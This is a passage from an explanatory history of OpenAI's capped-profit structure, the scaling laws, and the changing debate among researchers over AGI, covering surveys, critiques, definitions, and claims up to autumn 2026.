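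OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its board members to hold stakes in the company, and those members could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The investors' paperwork began with a warning that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so. In a later version, OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

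Two months after setting up the company, Altman spoke at an investors' event in San Francisco run by the newsletter StrictlyVC. His interviewer, Connie Loizos, asked how OpenAI would make money. "The honest answer is we have no idea," he said. OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no current plans to. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman told them they were free to laugh, but that he believed this would happen.

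He was candid with that audience about the risk. A start-up normally has to persuade investors that it can make a product and that customers will pay for it. OpenAI instead offered investors the prospect of AGI, which would supply both the product and the business plan once it existed. The company told Fortune (2019) that AGI, if it ever built one, was certain to be worth many times the cap. That may well be true, but it doesn't indicate how likely the company was to build one.

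The first backers included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, one of OpenAI's original donors. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune that this did not contradict the founding ideals, since OpenAI could refuse to license anything that went against its mission. OpenAI would not say what cap applied to Microsoft.

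OpenAI began earning revenue from customers without having built AGI. By 2020 it had a large language model, GPT-3, but could not think what to build with it. Altman says the company therefore charged other developers to use the model over the internet, hoping one of them would find a use for it. The only real businesses he remembers being built on it in that period wrote advertising copy. OpenAI's staff also noticed that people loved chatting with the model, although it was terrible at conversation, and this eventually led them to build ChatGPT.

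### What critics made of the change

TechCrunch thought OpenAI's profits might be limited "in name only". Vice said it was unclear how the company's technology would generate such profits at all. These complaints are in tension, since a company with no way to make money doesn't need a cap. But OpenAI relied on both possibilities when it told investors they might earn nothing and asked the public to trust it with a fortune.

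Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, gave a longer list of objections. He thought it was good for non-profit AI companies to exist, and there was now one fewer. He also objected that a lab that had changed its structure once could do so again. He asked what would stop it from raising the limit on investors' returns from 100 times to 1,000, and whether board members with financial stakes could use their wealth to take over the lab's decisions.

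OpenAI's profit cap did not last. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. Press reports in 2023 said the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it in four years. In May 2025 Altman told employees that OpenAI would move to a normal structure in which everyone has stock. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* (2026) dates the cap's removal to the restructuring of October 2025, though the wiki's own check of the source only partly confirmed this.

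Irpan was also right to worry about the board, although the pressure came from outside it. The non-profit's directors fired Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's staff, many of whom held stakes in its profits, threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within five days.

The best-known criticism was Karen Hao's February 2020 report for MIT Technology Review, based on three days at OpenAI's office and nearly three dozen interviews. She found that competition and the need for money had weakened its founding ideals of openness and collaboration. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a newsletter summary from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, lists some of her findings: employees signed non-disclosure agreements, OpenAI kept some projects quiet, and critics accused it of overstating its results. Some thought even the cap was a ploy, because a limit of 100 times the investment encourages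 people to imagine returns that large. Musk publicly agreed with the criticism.

The newsletter's editors were gentler, crediting OpenAI with several important breakthroughs and saying they would be happy to see its investors do well. But they warned that exaggerated claims could lead to a public backlash. Few researchers had made this argument in print when OpenAI launched, but by 2020 there was more reason to make it because OpenAI had investors to impress.

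TIME describes a reported, undisclosed agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI later made, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had a system capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In 2019 AGI was supposed to work out how to pay the investors, but under this agreement a system would count as AGI once it could generate enough profit to pay them.

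### From games and a robot hand to language models

OpenAI spent much of its early effort on games and robots. Altman says the staff wanted to build systems that showed whether their ideas worked, instead of only writing papers. In April 2019 OpenAI's team of five programs beat the world champions at Dota 2, a complicated battle game. That October a robot hand manipulated a Rubik's Cube into its solved state, succeeding 60% of the time from fairly easy starting positions and 20% of the time from the hardest. Altman says the hand could "sort of barely" do the cube, which is fair. He includes it among his memories of the beginning, though OpenAI was nearly four years old by then. OpenAI later closed its robotics team, partly because robots produce so little training data.

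The work on language started small in 2017, when Radford and two colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, one character at a time. The reviews supplied the right answers, so nobody had to label them. Inside the network, the researchers found a single unit, out of 4,096, whose value went one way for favourable reviews and the other way for hostile ones. They had not trained the network to detect sentiment, but tracking whether the reviewer was pleased evidently helped it predict the next character.

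Altman told Y Combinator that he thought Radford did this work alone. The paper also names Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, so Sutskever had at least some part in it. But Altman is probably right that the company was slow to understand why the work mattered, which was that a program might learn something useful about the world from the simple task of predicting text.

Radford and others then replaced the older type of network with a transformer, and in 2018 they trained the first model, GPT-1, on several thousand books. GPT-2 followed in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in the network) and could write several plausible paragraphs. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

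Some of the work on games proved useful later. OpenAI had trained its Dota players with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning procedure it had developed. It later used the same procedure to make ChatGPT more helpful, by rewarding the model for the kinds of answers people preferred. The result resembled what was on the old flip chart, with a large model first learning without labels and then being trained by reinforcement learning. Still, Altman says OpenAI could have "speedrun this whole thing" had it known in 2016 what it learned later.

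GPT-2 appeared a month before OpenAI began accepting investors and five months before Microsoft invested. Investors in 2019 could judge OpenAI by a program that wrote paragraphs, as well as by the goal and team that donors had funded in 2015, but nobody could yet tell them how much better a larger program would be.

### Scaling laws

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and their colleagues at OpenAI gave a partial answer in January 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. For every word, the model gives a probability to each word that might come next. The loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. (Models really predict pieces of words, but the principle is the same.)

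They found that loss fell smoothly as they used more computation, provided that they also chose a suitable model size and had enough data:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here C is the computation used in training. If C grows tenfold, the loss is multiplied by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so it falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. The table starts from an invented loss of 3, which means the model typically gives the right word a probability of about 5%.

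| Computation | Loss | Typical probability given to the right word |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10× | 2.67 | 7% |
| 100× | 2.38 | 9% |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 12% |
| about 1 million× | 1.50 | 22% |

Loss falls roughly with the 20th root of computation, so halving it takes 2 to the power of 20, or about a million, times as much computation. Such progress is very expensive but predictable, which matters a lot to people who are about to spend the money. Researchers can train a series of small models, draw a line through their losses and estimate the loss of a model 100 times as expensive before they pay for it. Altman describes OpenAI's belief in scale as "a hunch first", confirmed by data a few years later.

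Hao reported that OpenAI kept these results from the public for about six months because it considered them its main competitive advantage. The laboratory had been founded on sharing its research, and the secrecy shows that its leaders thought they had at last found something close to a method.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to use additional computation. Kaplan's group had advised that with ten times as much computation, a lab should make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's group found that model and text should grow at about the same rate, roughly 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of words. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used a similar amount of computation but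 was four times larger and trained on less than a quarter as much text.

Labs had therefore spent two years building models that were too big for the text they trained on. The revision did not overturn the main finding, since loss still fell predictably. But it was a reminder that a scaling law is a pattern in measurements, and nobody had derived it from a theory of why the networks work. Bubeck had asked for such a theory in 2015. The pattern could also stop holding at some untried size. It must level off eventually, because no model can predict every word a person will choose.

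Being able to predict a model's loss also doesn't mean being able to predict its abilities, because loss is an average over an enormous number of words, most of which have nothing to do with any particular skill. For example, nobody could have used a smooth curve of average loss to predict OpenAI's own GPT-3 results on three-digit addition, where a version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of the sums right and the full version, about 13 times larger, got 80%.

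Some of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right one time in eight. If it improves to 90% per digit, it gets nearly three answers in four. The underlying skill may have grown steadily while the score jumped. Steady growth makes forecasting easier when researchers know which skill to measure. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, but it admitted that some other abilities remained hard to forecast. AGI is harder still to forecast, because nobody knows what loss a model would need, or whether any loss would be low enough.

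### "Confident we know how to build AGI"

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI" in the traditional sense, which TIME takes to mean outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Two weeks later, to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly succeeded, he wrote that it would not release AGI the next month, "nor have we built it" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*).

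That is consistent, because an engineer can know how to build a bridge before building it. Altman's confidence is harder to reconcile with a remark by Noam Brown, one of OpenAI's leading researchers, who saw good reasons for optimism but wrote that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". Whether OpenAI knew how to build AGI depends on whether those problems could be solved with work alone or also required new ideas.

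Altman had discussed this with Y Combinator two months before. OpenAI divides progress into five levels: chatbots, reasoners that can work through a problem, agents that carry out long tasks, innovators that make discoveries, and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. He said he had expected the step from agents to innovators to need some "medium sized or larger new ideas". Then he saw what start-ups built at a one-day event with OpenAI's new reasoning model, o1. One team had connected the model to design software and used it to repeatedly improve an aircraft wing section, turning a shape that would not have flown into one with competitive lift. He said this demonstration and a few others had convinced him that people could get a huge amount of innovation out of the current models.

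The demonstration was impressive, but improving a wing section is a well-defined task with a number to maximise. Altman said an innovator should be able to explore something poorly understood over a long period. He may have had better evidence inside the company, but the evidence he offered in public was much weaker than the word "confident" suggests.

Others in the industry were unconvinced. Gary Marcus rejected the idea that AGI was basically a solved problem. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who by then ran Microsoft's AI division, called categorical declarations about whether AGI was possible on existing hardware "over the top". Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, so he had no obvious reason to play down OpenAI's prospects. Altman had a reason to sound sure, because OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and did not expect a profit until 2029.

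OpenAI began in 2015 with a goal and a list of research areas, and within ten years it had a procedure that had kept working through several rounds of spending. In January 2016, when a Reddit user offered Karpathy an imaginary processor from the distant future, he did not know what he would run on it. By 2025 any OpenAI researcher could have answered that they would train a larger language model on more data, then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, so that the model learned to reason at length before answering. They could also have estimated part of the result in advance.

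OpenAI could not show that its procedure would end in AGI. Altman told Sequoia Capital in 2025 that there was "no master plan" beyond making great models and good products, and that the company took the next one or two steps at a time. That is a sensible way to run a laboratory, but it is a weaker claim than knowing how to reach AGI. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), Brockman said that the company had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that they would reach AGI. Altman said the same year that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. To test such claims, an outsider has to know which threshold he means, and OpenAI has at different times defined AGI by the work a system can do and by the profit it can make.

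## What researchers say about the goal now that language models have improved

In 2007 Ben Goertzel thought it was progress that 50 of the 2,000 people at an AI conference might want to discuss human-level intelligence. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), which appeared three months before ChatGPT, surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Among respondents, 58% agreed that AGI should be an important concern for their field, and 57% agreed that recent research had brought it significantly closer. Each used whatever definition of AGI they preferred. Almost a quarter accepted the prospect of revolutionary change from AI but didn't think AGI should be an important concern, so some of the disagreement was probably about the term.

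Two years later ICLR, one of the main deep-learning conferences, hosted a workshop called "How Far Are We From AGI". A 2024 paper of the same name includes a poll of attendees, whose estimates of the time left until AGI ranged from one or two years to more than two decades. Researchers could now talk about AGI at a major conference without embarrassment, but they disagreed about what it meant, whether language models would lead to it and whether anyone should want it.

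### GPT-4 and the changes of view in 2023

Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft had early access to GPT-4. They thought its training data might include the answers to standard tests, so they invented many new tasks for *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid, which would spread the weight. They also had it draw a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for technical diagrams. When they removed the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to put it back, it added the horn to the head. They took this as a sign that the model had some grasp of what it had drawn.

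"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also reported that GPT-4 made mistakes in short sums and did badly on tasks that required planning ahead, since it writes one word or part of a word at a time and cannot go back. The paper suggested that a more complete AGI might need a method that went beyond predicting the next word, and conceded that its own approach was subjective and informal.

Gary Marcus replied within days that "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" was not really science. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company could check whether it included the tasks used to test the model. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that big companies were using the form of a research paper for publicity. Both complaints were fair. Marcus and Sap wanted better evidence for the paper's claim about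 AGI, and neither repeated the old complaint that AGI was an improper subject.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May and said he had changed his mind about when machines would become more intelligent than people. He had expected it to take 30 to 50 years or longer, but now thought it would take 5 to 20, though without much confidence. One reason was that GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any person, even though he estimated that it had about a hundredth as many connections as a brain. He thought its training procedure might therefore be better than the brain's way of learning. Another reason was that identical copies of a network can learn from different data and then combine their weights, whereas people have to use words to share what they have learned.

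In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate hearing that he had previously thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that it now looked possible within a few years or decades. He had already signed an open letter asking labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Shane Legg's date of 2028, which Hinton and Bengio had both once dismissed, is at the early end of Hinton's new range. But as language models improved, the two men grew more worried about the goal of AGI rather than concluding that the labs had been right to pursue it. In October 2025 both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there was strong public support for it and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A year later Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone,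 potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable to me", according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

### AAAI's survey of 2025

AAAI gave AGI its own chapter in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research. The report's 24-member panel included Stuart Russell and Rodney Brooks, as well as Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the society's panel on long-term AI in 2008–09. Bengio contributed to the AGI chapter. Panel members began a series of video discussions that December with one on AGI, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

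AAAI (2025) also surveyed its community for the report and got 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The month before, Yann LeCun had told AFP that "we are not going to get to human-level AI by just scaling up ..." (Fortune, 2025).

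The 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. The question about scaling was also ambiguous, because labs in 2025 were already adding reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming to their language models, and a respondent could count this as scaling or as a new approach.

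Gizmodo's headline, *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, overstated the result, because a researcher who thinks scaling will not be enough may still think it is necessary. But others on the panel were critical. TechSpot reports that Russell told New Scientist the vast investment in scaling was "misplaced". Of the people who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, the kind of AI that Demis Hassabis rejected in 2010.

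AAAI also asked whether researchers should pursue AGI directly. According to Teun van der Weij's summary of the report on the forum LessWrong, 23% favoured pursuing AGI directly and 77% favoured giving priority to systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. This is weaker evidence against the goal than it looks, because hardly anyone favours an unacceptable balance, and Anthropic would say that it was pursuing both AGI and an acceptable balance. Still, fewer than a quarter chose direct pursuit, the answer available to researchers who thought AGI should be the field's overriding aim.

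The Decoder reports that 70% of the same respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were ready, although 82% wanted the public to control any AGI that a private company built. In another survey, which Tech Brew (2025) reported a month later, 51% of researchers said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The question did not include a date, and a researcher could believe AGI was inevitable and still doubt that scaling would be enough.

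### Why the forecasts differ so much

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its main question is when unaided machines will be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", as the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* puts it. Respondents had to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. AI Impacts asks some of them for the year in which the chance of this will reach a given level, and others for the chance by a given year, because the two forms tend to get different answers.

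The group published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023, including NeurIPS and ICML. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey.

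AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every *occupation*. The table gives the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of each.

| Year of the answers | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The dates in the third column should therefore be no later than those in the second. AI Impacts does not know why they are so much later. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people picture a particular surgeon or plumber, which makes the machine seem further off. Because of this gap, a journalist could use the same 2024 survey to report that researchers expect AGI in 18 years or in 74.

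Both dates have moved closer in each round since 2022. This shift is better evidence than either date alone because the wording of the questions stayed much the same. But the sample probably contains too few people from the leading labs, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The answers were also more than 18 months old by publication, and language models had improved greatly in the meantime.

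The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. About a quarter of them put the chance at 25% or more. These are guesses about something with no precedent, but they come from researchers who publish at the same conferences where people laughed at Andrew Ng's joke about Alpha Centauri.

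The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. In its survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave 2050 as the year AGI would exist and the median superforecaster gave 2047.

The institute's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as that professional. A system that could replace accountants, programmers and novelists but not air traffic controllers would not meet it.

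The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the arrival of AGI indirectly. Experts gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this if it happened. An expert who thought AGI had arrived but expected colleagues to resist the label for a decade would give a later date. The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%. If half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40%, though medians for two separate questions don't combine exactly. The institute had already had to revise an earlier report on the panel because of an error involving this kind of question, in which people predict what other panellists will think.

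*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such work, points out that no expert has a record of predicting AGI, so nobody can tell whose forecasts deserve trust. Nearer predictions offer a partial check. The institute asked its panel to predict how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median answer was 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts had expected AI to improve only a little more in about eight months than it did in three weeks. This is a reason to suspect that the panel is too cautious, though it does not show that the 2050 forecast is wrong, since AGI on the institute's definition needs much more than programming.

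### The case against AGI as the field's goal

Researchers who think AGI is the wrong goal care less about when it might arrive. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough argument for this view in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. ICML published the paper, and two of its 16 authors worked at Google. The group describes six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse. They do not claim that AGI is impossible or far away.

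They call their first trap the illusion of consensus, in which people use "AGI" as though everyone meant the same thing by it, and so never discuss what they want. They think disagreement is useful when it is in the open, as it is when researchers disagree about the meaning of "privacy" and "fairness". The surveys support this complaint well. Forecasts of "AGI" differ by half a century depending on whether respondents take it to mean a machine that can do every task or one that can do every job.

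Another trap the paper describes is bad science. A researcher who reports that a model has "imagination" may have shown only that it can connect an object with its background in a picture. Machine-learning teams also often try many things, find one that scores well and write as if they had predicted the result. The paper argues that a vague goal makes this easier, because almost any good score can count as a step towards AGI. That is plausible, but these habits are also common in research that never mentions AGI, and the paper doesn't measure how much worse they are in research that does.

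They also argue that definitions of AGI hide value judgements. They cite Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence measure, which presents intelligence as a purely mathematical quantity even though somebody still has to decide which abilities count and how much. "Health" is similar, since doctors can measure blood pressure precisely but still have to decide what a healthy life is. Legg and Hutter had to choose the weights in their formula, though they might answer that they state those weights openly.

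"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" uses the term "goal lottery" for cases where a research goal gains support through luck or money. Deep learning, for example, revived partly because chips designed for parallel processing happened to suit it. The paper objects to OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work, since work can be profitable without being good for people or interesting to science. However, its example of the long neglect of neural networks can also support the case for pursuing AGI. Most of the field misjudged which research was worth doing then, and it could be misjudging AGI too.

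Their most practical objection is that pursuing generality is like taking on technical debt, the extra work that programmers leave for later when they take a shortcut. A company that builds software to read chest X-rays must decide what the software is for and can then test it on X-rays, whereas a company building a machine for everything can put that decision off. They list eight things that researchers mean by "general", such as handling many tasks, handling unfamiliar data or being trainable for a new task, and say that most papers never specify which.

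But generality has turned out to be more useful than this suggests. GPT-3 could translate, summarise and write advertising copy to some extent, though nobody had trained it specifically for any of these tasks. Customers evidently want one system that does many things, even if its makers cannot list them all beforehand. Such a system is still hard to test, which matters more as people rely on it more.

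The last trap is exclusion. AGI labs say they are building something for everyone, but the people it will affect have little part in choosing the goals, and neither do researchers in the fields it is supposed to take over. Training a leading model costs more than universities can afford, so a few companies set the direction. The paper also says that companies publicise their work as preprints, which no reviewer has checked, and that this gives the work the authority of science. It lists Bubeck's paper on GPT-4 as an example. Expensive computing and large companies would probably dominate AI even if nobody used the term AGI, but an open-ended goal gives companies a reason to keep building bigger models.

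"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" argues for replacing the single goal of AGI with many specific goals, using a wider range of methods and involving more people in choosing the goals. The paper can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve the problems it describes. It rejects that solution mainly because people want AGI to be a single vision that unites the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and because the word now excites hopes and fears that no careful definition can control.

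If the field must have a shared goal, they suggest "the support and benefit of human beings". That is at least as vague as AGI, and every AGI lab already claims to be pursuing it. Their argument for pursuing many specific goals is much stronger. It resembles Kenneth Stanley's case for funding curious people with different interests, but they put more emphasis on who gets to choose the goals.

### Ideological roots and present harms

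Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile P. Torres object to the goal's origins. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the race to build AGI to seven overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL. These include effective altruism; transhumanism, which seeks to improve human beings through technology; and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members, funders and ideas, and that they inherited from twentieth-century eugenics the hope of creating a superior kind of being. They think this hope leads companies to neglect the people AI affects now.

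Some of these connections are easy to confirm. Hassabis met DeepMind's first large investor through the Singularity Summit, and Goertzel's first AGI workshop brought academics together with futurists. But the goal is older than most of the movements. In 1955, John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed making machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence. Nils Nilsson mostly wanted machines that could do people's jobs.

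The origins of an idea don't determine its value. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed regression, and statisticians use it every day without sharing his politics. A history connecting AGI to eugenics cannot show that AGI would be bad, but it is a good reason to ask whose idea of a better future a lab is working towards.

Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. Gebru and Torres also argue, in a point that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, that this is hard to do when a company advertises a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". The buyer of such a system has no stated limit to rely on, such as the maximum load given for a bridge.

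Many critics add that talk of AGI distracts from existing harms. Gebru and three colleagues made this complaint in March 2023 about the open letter Bengio had signed. They thought it dwelt on imaginary future minds and ignored the exploitation of workers, the copying of other people's data and the growing power of a few companies.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from the technology's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about AI causing a catastrophe became more worried about that risk but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and they still cared more about these immediate harms.

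AAAI's respondents were also concerned about present problems. Asked about the most pressing ethical challenges, 75% chose misinformation and 59% chose privacy. 56% wanted better coordination between researchers working on short-term and long-term problems. But readers and survey respondents do not set laboratories' budgets, and a laboratory that hires ten people to study superintelligence may well hire fewer to study bias. In the AAAI survey, 58% said that research on AI ethics lacked resources.

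### Attempts to make AGI measurable

One reply to these objections is to define AGI clearly enough to check whether a machine has it. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a scale that rates a system's performance separately from its generality. ICML published the paper in 2024.

| Level | Performance compared with people | Example of a narrow system | Example of a general system |
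|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | As good as an unskilled adult, or slightly better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as half of skilled adults | Smart speakers | None |
| 3. Expert | At least as good as 90% of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least as good as 99% of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

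"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, suggested that most earlier definitions of AGI corresponded roughly to its level 2, at which a system does at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper rated capability separately from autonomy, meaning how far people let a system act alone, because a highly capable machine may be much safer as a tool than as an independent agent.

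The scale explains some of the confusion over dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition uses the 90th percentile, which puts it close to level 3. A researcher could therefore believe that AI had already reached level 2 and still give the institute a forecast of 2050.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give Morris and colleagues some credit for discussing disagreements about the goal openly. But Morris and colleagues proposed a scale without saying exactly which tasks a general system must do, or supplying a test to measure it. Dan Hendrycks's team later filled part of this gap with a list of ten cognitive domains. Any such list involves a choice about which abilities matter, however, and researchers who disagree about the choice will disagree about the score.

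### Whether AGI had arrived by autumn 2026

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell, published an essay called *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that a machine can be general without being good at everything, and compared the language models of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but historians still count it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could in principle run any program.

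OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr relayed in Greek. Part of the case for Astra was its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize foundation introduced the test in March, the best AI model scored less than 1%.

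ARC Prize gave Astra two scores on the day of its release. Astra got 62.7% with the supporting software that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

That caution fits a test proposed earlier by François Chollet, who created the first ARC puzzles. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote him as saying that AGI will exist when it becomes "outright impossible" to create benchmarks that are easy for people and impossible for AI. A model can get full marks on one set of puzzles and still fail the next. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubted that ARC's puzzles would do more good than harm, because they expected companies to chase high scores for publicity. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% partly supports this concern, since a company can advertise the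 higher figure. But ARC Prize published both figures, so anybody could see how much the software had contributed.

According to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. LeCun said that month that language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French site Alliancy. He had been saying so for years, while language models learned to do many things that he and other critics had thought they could not. But his claim is about the route to human-level intelligence, and a high score on puzzles doesn't refute it if the best models still can't do ordinary things that people can, such as learn a new job over several months.

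A Cybernews poll suggests how divided researchers were. The technology news site questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI in a survey held during the first nine days of October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. 22% said AGI already existed, another 44% expected it within five years, and only 4% thought nobody could build it.

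Yet 52% also said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 people were in both groups, and they must either expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened. Only 19% were sure that current methods were enough. The sample is tiny, and the people who answered a news site's questions may not be typical, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, some researchers were evidently confident about when AGI would arrive but doubtful about the method, as some founders had been in 2015.

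Nearly 40% of respondents to the Cybernews poll wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. This figure may come from the same poll, with those who wanted a complete halt included.

In September, more than 20 researchers from universities and AI labs published a joint warning about an intelligence explosion. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that some of their extrapolations, which they called tentative, suggested that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. In 2009, most members of AAAI's panel had doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen.
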